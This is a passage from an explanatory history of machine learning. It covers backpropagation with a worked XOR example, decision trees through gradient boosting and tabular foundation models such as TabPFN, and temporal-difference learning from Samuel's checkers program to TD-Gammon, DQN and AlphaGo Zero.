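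Suppose a network is learning exclusive-or and both inputs are 1, so the right answer is 0. Hidden unit A has input weights of 1 and −1, and hidden unit B has input weights of 0.5 and 0.5. The output unit weights A by 2 and B by −1. No unit has a bias term. The loss is half the squared error, so its slope with respect to the output is the output minus the right answer.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
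|---|---|---|
| Output of A | *f*(1 − 1) | 0.500 |
| Output of B | *f*(0.5 + 0.5) | 0.731 |
| Output of the network | *f*(2 × 0.500 − 1 × 0.731) | 0.567 |
| Slope of the loss at the output unit's sum | (0.567 − 0) × 0.567 × 0.433 | 0.139 |
| Slope at A's sum | 0.139 × 2 × 0.500 × 0.500 | 0.070 |
| Slope at B's sum | 0.139 × (−1) × 0.731 × 0.269 | −0.027 |

The slope for a weight is the slope at the sum it feeds, multiplied by the signal it carries. Both inputs are 1, so the slope is 0.070 for each of A's input weights and −0.027 for each of B's. For the output unit's weights, the slopes are 0.139 × 0.500 = 0.070 and 0.139 × 0.731 = 0.102.

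With a step size of 1, A's input weights become 0.930 and −1.070, B's both become 0.527, and the output unit's become 1.930 and −1.102. The network now gives 0.520 instead of 0.567, which is closer to 0. A's output, which raises the answer, has dropped to 0.465, and B's output, which lowers it, has risen to 0.742.

### Who discovered it

The chain rule dates from the 17th century, and engineers working on control problems used related methods around 1960. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish master's student, published the modern backpropagation algorithm in 1970, with working code. He wanted to trace how rounding errors build up in long calculations and did not apply the algorithm to neural networks. Paul Werbos developed the method independently in the early 1970s, described it in his 1974 doctoral thesis, and applied it to neural networks in 1982.

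David Parker and Yann Le Cun had each arrived at similar procedures by 1985, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams issued their report. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, the short version the three published in *Nature* in 1986, credits Parker and Le Cun but cites neither Linnainmaa nor Werbos. The contribution of Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams was to show what hidden units could learn with backpropagation, which made the method popular.

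### What the hidden units learned

In their 1985 report, Rumelhart and colleagues took up Minsky and Papert's challenge directly. They trained networks on exclusive-or hundreds of times and failed only twice, when gradient descent got stuck in a local minimum. They avoided Rosenblatt's problem of identical units by starting with small random weights. Their networks also learned parity for up to eight inputs. In a network with four inputs, the hidden units had learned to count how many inputs were off. This is consistent with the 1969 theorem, since the hidden units were connected to all the inputs.

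In the *Nature* paper, a network with six inputs learned to detect whether a pattern of ones and zeros was symmetrical. It needed only two hidden units and took 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns. Each hidden unit gave mirror-image positions equal and opposite weights, so the weighted inputs from a symmetrical pattern summed to zero. The weights on each side were in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, which gave each of the eight possible half-patterns a different total, so only symmetrical patterns summed to zero.

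Another network learned about two family trees, one English and one Italian, which had the same structure and 24 people in total. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", it had to name the relative. Every person had a separate input unit, so the input contained no information about who was similar to whom. Rumelhart and colleagues trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts and found that one hidden unit had come to distinguish English people from Italians, another generations, and a third branches of the family. The network also got the four remaining facts right. Four test questions are weak evidence that it had learned the structure of the families, but the hidden units are better evidence, because the training data didn't label anyone's nationality or generation.

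### Why deep networks had to wait

These problems were tiny, and larger networks ran into difficulties. One was the vanishing gradient. The slope of the logistic function is never more than 0.25, and it is 0.09 when a unit's output is 0.9. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by this slope at every layer. If there is only one route through ten layers and its weights are about 1, the gradient shrinks to at most 0.25<sup>10</sup>, or about a millionth, of its original size, so the early layers hardly learn. Large weights can instead make the gradient grow out of control.

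Rumelhart and colleagues had noticed that the slope approaches zero as a unit's output nears 0 or 1, but they thought this helped keep learning stable. Sepp Hochreiter, a student in Munich, analysed the problem in 1991. It is especially bad in networks that read sequences, because each time step acts as another layer. His work led to LSTM, a network designed to preserve the gradient over many steps.

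Data and computers were just as limiting. The 1989 digit reader took three days to train. Training the same network on as many images as the ImageNet training set contains would have taken about a year, and photographs called for a much larger network. It was also unclear whether backpropagation was the method to pursue. *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, Hinton's 1989 review, describes several gradient-descent procedures as recent discoveries.

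LeCun, Bengio and Hinton later recalled that by the late 1990s most machine-learning researchers had given up on neural networks, partly because they expected gradient descent to get stuck in poor solutions. The 1985 experiments suggested that this rarely happened, but sceptics had some reason to doubt that results from such small networks would carry over to large ones, since people had wrongly expected the Logic Theorist's success with short proofs to carry over to larger problems.

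This time the small results carried over. AlexNet, which was trained by backpropagation, won the ImageNet contest 42 years after Linnainmaa's thesis and 26 years after the *Nature* paper. In 1969, a year before Linnainmaa published the algorithm, sceptics took the lack of a good training rule as a sign that none was worth looking for. Sceptics in the 1990s had the rule and blamed it for poor results that were due in large part to small datasets and slow computers. The long wait was therefore weak evidence that the method had failed, but it was not evidence that the method would succeed. Rosenblatt's chance-based corrections are as old as the 1961 book, and faster computers have not made them the standard way to train networks.

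## Decision trees and their descendants, 1963 to today

When Lighthill complained that AI programs depended on detailed knowledge supplied by people, some researchers were already deliberately building programs around such knowledge. These programs, called expert systems, hold a specialist's knowledge as rules of the form "if these things are true, conclude this". MYCIN, developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to suggest which bacteria were causing a serious infection and which antibiotics to give. Like the Logic Theorist, it worked backwards, in this case from a possible diagnosis to the facts that would support it.

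An engineer usually wrote an expert system's rules by interviewing a specialist at length. Quinlan (1986) reported in *Induction of Decision Trees* that this typically produced a few rules per day of work, while a complex task could need hundreds or even thousands. At three rules a day, a system with 1,000 rules would take more than 300 working days. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading builder of expert systems, called this the bottleneck. Decision trees offered a way around it, because the specialist only had to supply examples with the right answers and a program worked out the rules.

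### From surveys to chess endgames

Decision trees began outside AI, as a way to analyse surveys that James Morgan and John Sonquist of the University of Michigan proposed in 1963. A computer would split the respondents into two groups whose incomes, for example, differed as much as possible, and then split each group again in the same way. Morgan and Sonquist wanted to find effects that depend on a combination of factors, which a simple weighted sum misses. A degree might, for instance, raise income a lot for older people but little for younger ones.

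The psychologist Earl Hunt and two colleagues published a related method, the Concept Learning System, in 1966. It looked several splits ahead, like minimax in chess, and weighed the cost of each measurement against the cost of a wrong answer. This could take a lot of computation.

Ross Quinlan's program ID3, from the late 1970s, replaced lookahead with a quick formula. He wrote it after the AI researcher Donald Michie challenged him to predict whether a chess player with a king and knight would lose to a king and rook within a given number of moves, using features of the position. In one chess test, 49 yes-or-no features reduced 1.4 million positions to 715 different descriptions. Quinlan trained trees on a random fifth of these, and they classified over 84% of the rest correctly. Always guessing the more common answer would have been right about 65% of the time, so this was a real but moderate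 success. People still had to think of the 49 features, so the program removed only part of the bottleneck.

Companies soon sold programs of this kind, and Westinghouse credited one with raising revenue from a nuclear-fuel process by more than ten million dollars a year.

### How a tree grows

A decision tree is a set of tests arranged like a search tree. Each test checks one column of a table, each branch is a possible result, and each end point, or leaf, gives an answer. Quinlan explains how to build one using the example of 14 Saturday mornings, of which 9 were suitable for an unspecified activity and 5 were not.

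The program wants groups in which all the answers are the same. It measures how mixed a group is by its entropy, in bits:

entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − *q* log₂ *q*

where *p* is the share of "yes" answers and *q* the share of "no" answers. Entropy is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if they are evenly divided. For 9 yes and 5 no, it is 0.940. The information gain of a column is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy of the groups after it, with larger groups counting for more.

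| Column | Yes and no answers in each group | Average entropy after the split | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook | sunny 2 and 3; overcast 4 and 0; rain 3 and 2 | 0.694 | 0.247 |
| Humidity | high 3 and 4; normal 6 and 1 | 0.788 | 0.152 |
| Wind | calm 6 and 2; windy 3 and 3 | 0.892 | 0.048 |
| Temperature | hot 2 and 2; mild 4 and 2; cool 3 and 1 | 0.911 | 0.029 |

Outlook has the highest gain, so it becomes the first test. All the overcast mornings were suitable, so that branch ends in "yes". The program then repeats the procedure within each remaining group. Humidity perfectly separates the suitable sunny mornings from the unsuitable ones, and wind does the same for the rainy mornings. The finished tree has three tests and five leaves, and anyone can read it as a list of rules, such as "if it is sunny and humidity is high, then no".

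Information gain is a heuristic in the same sense as those of the 1950s. Even a small table allows a huge number of trees, but ID3 builds only one, choosing the column with the highest gain at each step and never revisiting a choice, so it may miss a better tree. This can happen with exclusive-or, the problem the perceptron could not solve. The two inputs together determine the answer, but neither has any gain on its own, so information gain does not rank them above a column of random numbers.

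Gain also favours columns with many values. A patient number, which is different in every row, would have the highest possible gain but be useless for new patients. C4.5, Quinlan's 1993 successor to ID3, reduces this bias by dividing the gain by the entropy of the split itself, which is large when a column breaks the data into many small groups.

### Overfitting and pruning

A tree can keep splitting until it fits every training example, including any that contain errors. If someone had wrongly recorded the first overcast morning as a "no", the smallest tree that fits all 14 examples would grow from a total of 8 tests and leaves to 12 to separate that morning from the other overcast ones.

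Quinlan dealt with this by stopping early. His program tested statistically whether a column's apparent gain could easily be due to chance, and ignored the column if so. But stopping early can also cut off a split that becomes useful only after one more step, as in exclusive-or.

Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone took the opposite approach in their 1984 book *Classification and Regression Trees*, known as CART. Their program grows a large tree and then prunes it, looking for the smaller tree with the lowest

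cost = training errors + α × number of leaves

where α is the price of a leaf. In the weather example, the extra branch removes one error and adds two leaves, so the program cuts it off if α is more than 0.5. To choose α, it repeatedly trains on most of the data and tests on the rest. CART can also predict numbers such as prices, by giving each leaf the average of its training examples.

### Forests and boosting

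Even with pruning, small changes in the data can produce a very different tree. The single wrong label would reduce outlook's gain from 0.247 to 0.060 and raise humidity's to 0.258, so ID3 would test humidity first instead of outlook.

Averaging many trees turns this instability into an advantage. If the predictions of *B* trees each have variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

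ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / *B*

If the correlation between trees is 0.3, averaging a hundred of them reduces the variance to about 31% of a single tree's. Adding more trees barely helps after that, because averaging can't remove the variance the trees share. Breiman's random forests (2001) reduce this shared variance by training each tree on a different random sample of the rows and considering only a few randomly chosen columns at each split. The forest usually becomes more accurate, even though the individual trees become slightly less so.

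Gradient boosting, which Friedman published in the same year, builds small trees one after another, and each new tree predicts the error that remains. Suppose four houses of 50, 70, 90 and 150 square metres cost 100, 130, 190 and 300 thousand dollars. The program first predicts the average price, 180 thousand dollars, for every house. It then fits a single-split tree to the errors, adds half of that tree's output to each predicted price, and repeats.

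| House | Price | First guess | After one tree | After two trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m² | 100 | 180 | 160 | 137.5 |
| 70 m² | 130 | 180 | 160 | 137.5 |
| 90 m² | 190 | 180 | 160 | 182.5 |
| 150 m² | 300 | 180 | 240 | 262.5 |
| Total squared error | | 23,400 | 9,000 | 2,925 |

The first tree separates the largest house from the others, and the second separates the two smaller houses from the two larger ones. Adding only a fraction of each tree's prediction slows learning but reduces overfitting. Friedman recognized that this is a form of gradient descent in which each step adds a tree instead of adjusting weights. The same procedure therefore works for any loss whose slope the program can calculate.

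XGBoost, a fast version of boosting by Tianqi Chen and Carlos Guestrin, made the method the standard tool for tabular data. It penalises extra leaves, as CART does, and handles large tables and missing values. According to Chen and Guestrin's 2016 paper, 17 of the 29 winning solutions that the contest site Kaggle described on its blog in 2015 used XGBoost. Microsoft's LightGBM and Yandex's CatBoost soon followed.

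### Why neural networks lost on tables

By 2015 neural networks dominated image recognition, and many researchers expected them to dominate tabular data next. New networks for tables appeared regularly, often with claims that they outperformed boosted trees, but these claims tended not to hold on new datasets.

In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022), Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux ran a more careful comparison on 45 datasets, with at most 10,000 training rows in the main tests. They tried about 400 combinations of settings for each method on each dataset, which took 20,000 hours of computing in total. The tree methods were ahead of deep learning regardless of how many combinations were tried.

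They also altered the data to find out why. Smoothing out irregularities in the training answers made the trees much less accurate but hardly affected the networks, which suggests that the networks had not been learning the irregular patterns. Such patterns are common in tables. For example, a loan rule may change abruptly at a certain income, and a tree can represent that with a single split.

Useless columns were another problem for the networks. A standard network starts by mixing all its inputs, and would learn just as well if someone replaced age and income with two blends of them. A tree tests the original columns one at a time, so it can easily leave out the ones that don't help.

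AlexNet's victory in 2012 was a poor guide to what would happen with tables. Ten years later, the best method for photographs was a neural network, but the best method for a typical spreadsheet was a descendant of a 1963 technique for analyzing survey data. Tables are an important case because banks, hospitals and insurers keep much of their data in them. For at least a decade, deep learning and decision trees each led in a different area, although a chronological list of milestones makes it look as if each technique replaced the one before.

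### The lead changes, 2025 to 2026

The network that overtook the trees on small tables was a transformer, the kind of network behind ChatGPT. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained it on around 100 million artificial tables, instead of training a new network on each real table as is usual. To make a table, their program generated a random chain of causes and effects, recorded some of the quantities as columns, and picked one as the answer. The network learned to predict hidden answers from the rows whose answers were given. Decision trees generated some of the artificial patterns, so the training also covered the kind of abrupt rule that earlier networks had failed to learn.

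The result, TabPFN, is called a foundation model because one round of training serves many later tasks. Given a new table, it reads the rows with known answers and predicts the rest without changing its weights. Hollmann and colleagues tested it on 57 datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. After tuning, TabPFN scored 0.952 on the classification datasets and CatBoost scored 0.822. These scores measure relative performance rather than accuracy, with 1 for the best result of any method on a dataset and 0 for the worst. The 10,000-row limit still covered 76% of the datasets on OpenML, a popular collection.

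Results from different papers are hard to compare because each uses its own datasets. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier comparisons and kept only 51, rejecting duplicates, unrealistic tasks and others that did not meet its criteria. It rates methods by Elo, the system used for chess players, in which a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of the time. At the benchmark's launch in June 2025, CatBoost was the best method with ordinary tuning. Neural networks were slightly ahead when each method could also combine several tuned versions of itself. TabPFN led clearly on the small tables it could handle.

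By September 2026, the contest on TabArena was no longer close. The table shows ratings and times from *TabPFN-3.5* (Jäger, Erickson and colleagues, 2026). The times are only roughly comparable because the methods did not all run on the same hardware.

| Method | Elo | Seconds to train, per 1,000 rows | Seconds to predict, per 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1866 | 1.8 | 0.44 |
| LightGBM, tuned and combined | 1404 | 417 | 2.64 |
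| CatBoost, tuned and combined | 1394 | 1,346 | 0.34 |
| CatBoost, default settings | 1355 | 5.9 | 0.02 |
| XGBoost, tuned and combined | 1352 | 693 | 1.69 |

A 462-point lead over the best trees corresponds to winning about 93% of comparisons. Other foundation models have since moved ahead. LimiX-2 and Nvidia's Kumo-Tabular were both in the top three of TabArena's 109 entries on 16 November 2026, according to Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026).

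These models still have unexpected weaknesses. Neuralk-AI also tested ten of them on the parity of eight inputs, a problem related to the one in Minsky and Papert's theorem, with 5% of the answers deliberately wrong. Three reached the best possible accuracy of 95.4% and a fourth came close, but Kumo-Tabular reached only 67.4% and the rest did worse.

### Where the older methods hold on

TabArena's tables are small to medium in size, and its tests assume that new rows resemble the old ones. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) made the tests harder, using 142 datasets with up to a million training rows. Some tasks require predictions for a later period, and others for a group missing from the training data, such as a new hospital. Foundation models were clearly best on half of the datasets, level with the best older method on another fifth, and worse on the remaining 42.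 Only two dataset properties reliably put them at a disadvantage: more than 100,000 training rows and the need to predict for unseen groups.

The size limit has risen quickly, from 1,000 rows for the first TabPFN to a million for TabPFN-3 in May 2026. But Purucker and colleagues found TabPFN-3 far behind on tables with more than 100,000 rows. TabPFN-3.5 has narrowed the gap and ranks first on their benchmark overall. Jäger and colleagues still found that carefully tuned ordinary neural networks were more accurate than TabPFN-3.5 on large tables and when predicting for later periods or for groups not in the training data. Trees are therefore no longer the most accurate choice on average, even where foundation models are weakest.

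Averages can hide exceptions, though. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN-2.5 with twelve older methods on twelve medical tasks, such as predicting whether a cancer patient would survive five years. The best older method, always a combination of trees, beat TabPFN-2.5 on ten of the tasks. This comparison favours the trees somewhat, because it compares one model with the best of twelve on each task, and TabPFN-2.5 is no longer the latest version. Most of the differences were also tiny, at most 0.02 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But TabPFN-2.5 typically took more than five times as long to run, so a hospital would have gained little by switching to it.

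Speed and cost may keep trees in use after they lose the lead in accuracy. With default settings, CatBoost makes predictions about twenty times as fast as TabPFN-3.5 and doesn't need a graphics processor. *Pocket Foundation Models* (2026) combines the two approaches by training boosted trees to imitate a foundation model, so that an ordinary computer can make the predictions.

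## Temporal-difference learning, 1959 to today

The perceptron, decision trees and the digit reader of 1989 all learned from examples that came with the right answer. A checkers player, by contrast, makes dozens of moves before finding out who has won, and the result doesn't show which moves were responsible. Temporal-difference learning avoids waiting for the result by using later judgements to correct earlier ones.

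### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote the earliest known program of this kind in his spare time. The program, which he described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), chose its moves by minimax, as Shannon had proposed for chess, and looked at least three moves ahead. It scored each position with a weighted sum of 16 features, such as mobility, plus a term for the number of pieces on each side.

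Samuel wanted the program to find the weights itself, so it kept the score it had given a position and compared it with the score it got one turn later by looking ahead. If a position scored +2 at first and the later search gave +5, the first score was probably too low, because the later one takes account of more of the game and is usually more reliable. The program then gave more weight to the features that had raised the first score and less to those that had lowered it. Samuel pointed out that a perfect version would be equivalent to looking ahead to the end of the game.

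The method required only that the scores agree with one another, so a formula that gave every position the same score would meet the requirement but be useless. Samuel fixed the weight on the piece count to discourage this, but the program still sometimes got worse as it played itself. When that happened, he set its largest weight to zero and let it continue.

In an early test of 28 games, the program started out playing extremely poorly and became what Samuel called "a better-than-average player". It still hadn't learned to win with two kings against one.

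Its reputation soon far exceeded that. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut whom IBM billed as one of the country's foremost. According to an account by Jonathan Schaeffer, who later built a much stronger checkers program called Chinook, Nealey had not yet won even his state's championship, and he lost by giving away a king in a drawn position. The program then made a blunder that would have let him draw, but Samuel praised the move in his notes on the game as a master stroke. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints Schaeffer's account. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contestants for the world championship and lost all eight.

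Samuel was more candid about his program's weaknesses than his admirers were. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), he wrote that it still could not outplay masters. A later draft, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), concedes that even players below master level had learned to steer it into positions it handled very badly.

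Schaeffer and Lake (1996), in *Solving the Game of Checkers*, note that the historical record still treats the Nealey game as having solved checkers. This exaggeration made an open problem look solved. When Schaeffer asked a Canadian funding official in 1992 why the agency had rejected his checkers research, the official asked whether Samuel hadn't solved the game thirty years earlier.

### Rewards, values and Sutton's rule

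Samuel's idea needed a link to something outside the program's own scores. The general theory gets it from rewards. A reward is a number that the learner receives after a step, such as 1 for winning a game and 0 for anything else. A value function, *V*, estimates how much reward will follow from a given state. Later rewards usually count for less, so the formula multiplies them by a discount, γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

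value = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

Everything after the first reward equals γ times the value of the next state, *s*′. If the estimates are right, *V*(*s*) should therefore equal *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) on average. The temporal-difference error is the amount by which it doesn't:

error = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

new *V*(*s*) = old *V*(*s*) + step size × error

Richard Sutton's *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988) gave this family of methods its name and its first proofs. Most of the paper concerns predictions of a single final outcome, for which the error is the next prediction minus the current one. The version with rewards and a discount comes near the end.

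Suppose a learner walks from A to B to C and then finishes, with a reward of 1 for the last step and no reward before that. The discount is 0.9, the step size is 0.5, and all values start at zero.

| | *V*(A) | *V*(B) | *V*(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After walk 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After walk 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After walk 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| After walk 4 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| True value | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

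On the first walk, the steps from A and B produce no error, because all the estimates are zero. The last step has an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so *V*(C) rises to 0.5. On the second walk, the step from B to C has an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, which raises *V*(B) to 0.225. With each walk, the reward affects the estimate one state further back.

A learner that waited for the final outcome would do better here, because after a single walk it would move its estimate for every state halfway to the true value, giving 0.405, 0.45 and 0.5. Temporal-difference learning has the advantage when luck affects the outcome.

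In Sutton's example, a player reaches an unfamiliar position, then one known to lose 90% of the time, and then wins by luck. If the unfamiliar position's estimated value starts at 0.5 and the step size is again 0.5, learning from the outcome raises the estimate to 0.75. Learning from the next position, which is worth 0.1, lowers it to 0.3. The lower estimate is much closer to the true value, because the luck had nothing to do with the unfamiliar position. But if the bad position always led to a win when reached by this route, learning from the outcome would give the better estimate.

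Sutton compared the two approaches on the task of predicting the chance that a random walk along a row of five states would leave at the right-hand end. He generated 100 training sets of ten walks each. When the learners went over each set repeatedly until their estimates settled, learning from the final outcome gave the worst predictions and pure temporal-difference learning gave the best. Outcome learning fits the training walks as closely as possible, including their chance variations. Sutton proved that temporal-difference learning instead converges on the predictions implied by the most likely model of the process that produced the walks, provided each state has its own distinct description.

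### TD(λ) and Q-learning

Moving information back one state at a time is slow. Sutton's TD(λ) also applies each error to earlier states, multiplying it by λ and by the discount for every step back. With λ at 0.5 in the chain above, the first walk would raise *V*(C) by 0.5, *V*(B) by 0.225 and *V*(A) by 0.101. Setting λ to 0 gives the basic rule, and setting it to 1 amounts to waiting for the outcome. In Sutton's experiments with a single pass through each set of random walks, a λ of about 0.3 worked best.

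Values of states are enough to choose a move in a board game, because the rules say which position each move leads to. A robot in an unfamiliar building has no such rules. In his 1989 doctoral thesis at Cambridge, Chris Watkins proposed learning a value for each action in each state, *Q*(*s*, *a*). The update, known as Q-learning, is

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + step size × [*r* + γ × (highest *Q* in *s*′) − old *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

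Suppose an action with a value of 2 earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state whose two actions have values of 4 and 6. With the same discount and step size as before, the error is 1 + 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 4.4, so the action's value rises to 4.2. The rule uses the 6 even if the learner then takes the other action to explore. A learner can therefore try bad actions and still learn the value of the best ones. Watkins and Peter Dayan later proved that the values become correct if the learner stores them in a table, keeps trying every action in every state, and reduces the step size suitably.

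### TD-Gammon

Backgammon has more than 10<sup>20</sup> positions, too many to store in a table. Deep search is also impractical, because 21 possible dice rolls with about 20 legal moves each give a branching factor of around 400. Gerald Tesauro of IBM replaced the table with a neural network. The network estimated each side's chances of an ordinary or a double win, and the program played the move that led to the best estimate (Tesauro, 1995, *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*). TD(λ) supplied the errors, and backpropagation used them to calculate the weight changes.

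The network learned by playing both sides. It began with random weights, and its first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in games between people. Within a few thousand games it had learned basic tactics such as hitting exposed pieces. A version with 40 hidden units, given only the number of pieces at each location, matched Neurogammon after 200,000 games. Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, had learned from expert games and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad.

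Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-designed features to the input, creating TD-Gammon. Its strength therefore came partly from human knowledge, unlike that of the 40-unit network. From version 2.0, the program also looked one move further ahead.

| Version | Training games | Result against top players | Average loss per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 300,000 | 13 points down after 51 games | 0.25 |
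| 2.0 | 800,000 | 7 points down after 38 games | 0.18 |
| 2.1 | 1,500,000 | 1 point down after 40 games | 0.03 |

Forty games of backgammon involve a lot of luck, so the last row alone can't show that TD-Gammon equalled the best humans. Experts' analysis of its individual moves is more convincing. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top players, analysed dozens of its games and concluded that its positional judgement was far better than his own, though he could still beat it on technical points.

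Players also changed their opening moves. For thirty years, experts who rolled 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had almost always moved a piece to a valuable but exposed point. TD-Gammon instead split the two pieces at the back. When it played out both choices thousands of times, splitting them did better. A few leading players tried this in tournaments, and by 1995 the old move had virtually disappeared.

The network did this even though its value estimates were often off by a tenth of a point or more. The candidate moves in any one turn lead to similar positions, so the errors in their estimates are also similar and mostly cancel when the program compares them.

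### Why other games did not follow

TD-Gammon's method seemed widely applicable, since nothing in TD(λ) is specific to backgammon. Researchers quickly tried it on chess, Go and Othello, with some encouraging results. One chess program's rating on an internet server rose from 1650 to 2100 in 308 games. But nothing comparable to TD-Gammon followed for years.

Tesauro had already identified several features of backgammon that help a learner. The dice lead self-play into a wide variety of positions, whereas a chess program playing itself may repeat a narrow set of games that never expose its weaknesses. Even random play eventually finishes a game of backgammon, so the learner always gets a result. Small changes in a position usually make small changes to the chance of winning. A program that judges positions by a simple weighted sum of the pieces' locations plays better than a typical human beginner,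 so the network has something easy to learn first. In chess or Go, the worth of a piece depends much more on the pieces around it.

In *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, Pollack and Blair argued that temporal differences were not essential. They took a network with 3,980 weights, made a challenger by adding random noise to them, and played the two against each other. If the challenger won enough games, they moved the current network's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's. After 100,000 rounds of this crude procedure, the network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a strong public program, and their best players won about 45%. They judged this to be roughly the level of Tesauro's early networks and credited self-play and backgammon itself, where a single roll can change who is likely to win.

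The claim of equal strength was wrong. In *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”* (1998), Tesauro tested his 1992 networks against Pubeval and found that one the same size as Pollack and Blair's won 56% of its games. He estimated the gap at 400 to 550 rating points, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one. He suspected that random changes had produced only the simple weighted sum, while TD learning had also learned how the pieces' positions interact.

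Tesauro's figures show that the learning method mattered. The experiment still supports Pollack and Blair's broader point, because a game in which random changes get that far is unusually favorable to learning. TD-Gammon's success alone could not show how much was due to the method and how much to the game. Anyone who concluded in 1992 that self-play would soon master the other classic board games would have been more than twenty years early about Go, though self-play did eventually succeed there.

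### Atari games, 2013 to 2015

There was also a technical obstacle: temporal-difference learning trains a network towards targets that the same network produces, so an error in the estimated value of one state can cause errors in others. In the 1990s researchers constructed examples in which these estimates grew without limit.

DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, found a combination that was stable enough in practice. Its deep Q-network (DQN) used a convolutional network to turn the last four frames of an Atari game into a *Q* value for each joystick action. DQN stored its recent experience and trained on random samples of it, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and training on them in order would pull the weights in one direction. The 2015 version also calculated its targets with an older copy of the network, updated only at intervals, so that the targets did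 not shift at every step.

In 2013 DeepMind reported that DQN outperformed earlier learning methods on six of seven games and an expert human on three. The 2015 paper in *Nature* covered 49 games, and DQN reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. DeepMind used the same design and settings for every game but trained a new network for each one, on about 38 days' worth of play, whereas the human tester had practised each game for about two hours.

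DQN scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb ladders and avoid a skull before earning any points. Random actions almost never get that far, and without a reward the updates have nothing to pass back.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

Go has around 250 legal moves in a typical position, and nobody had managed to write a good scoring formula for it. DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned one. DeepMind first trained a network to predict the moves of strong amateurs, using about 30 million positions from an online server, and then improved it through self-play. A second network, the value network, learned to predict the winner from another 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016.

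AlphaGo Zero, announced in 2017, used no human games. It started with the rules and a network with random weights, and repeated the following cycle:

1. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.
2. The program runs 1,600 simulations. Each follows promising moves down the search tree to a new position, gets the network's estimate for it, and averages that estimate into the value of every move along the way.
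3. The program plays one of the moves that the simulations tried most often.
4. After the game, training moves the network's probabilities towards the share of simulations that each move received, and its estimates towards the actual result.

In step 2, the program picks the move with the highest total of

average value + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

where *P* is the network's probability for the move, *n* is the number of simulations that have tried it, *N* is the number for all moves together, and *c* is a constant. The table gives made-up figures after 100 simulations, with *c* = 1.

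| Move | *P* | *n* | Average value | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 70 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.3 | 29 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The next simulation tries C, because one poor result is too little evidence to dismiss it. If C's average stays at 0.30, its total falls to about 0.64 and the search turns to B. The network had favoured A, but B is doing better, so B will probably end up with more than its original 30% of the simulations. Training then raises the network's probability for B in positions like this one.

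Search and learning thus compensate for each other's weaknesses. The network's probabilities keep the search from spreading over hundreds of moves, and its value estimates make it unnecessary to play every line to the end. The search in turn finds mistakes in the network's initial estimates, which provides better targets for training the network. Samuel's program had used look-ahead in the same way. However, the value networks of AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero learned from final results rather than temporal differences, so they descend more from Samuel's idea of self-improvement than from Sutton's rule.

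After training for three days on 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days, reached an Elo rating of 5,185. Without search, the same network was rated 3,055, below the 3,739 of the version that had defeated Lee.

The first of these runs used only about three times as many games as TD-Gammon 2.1, but it did far more computation per game, running 1,600 simulations with a much larger network for every move. The search also exposed weaknesses in the program's play that self-play alone might not have corrected. The program added random noise to its move choices to create the variety that dice provide in backgammon.

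AlphaZero applied the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and by 2018 it had beaten a leading program in each. It achieved the generality people had hoped for from TD-Gammon, at least for two-player games with known rules and no hidden information. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors just to generate the training games.

Self-play still left weaknesses. In 2022 and 2023, researchers trained an opponent to find them in KataGo, a superhuman Go program built on AlphaGo Zero's methods. The opponent won more than 97% of its games by causing KataGo to misjudge groups of stones that formed a ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and won 14 games out of 15. Samuel's critics had done much the same to his checkers program, although KataGo was otherwise far stronger.

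### From games to language models

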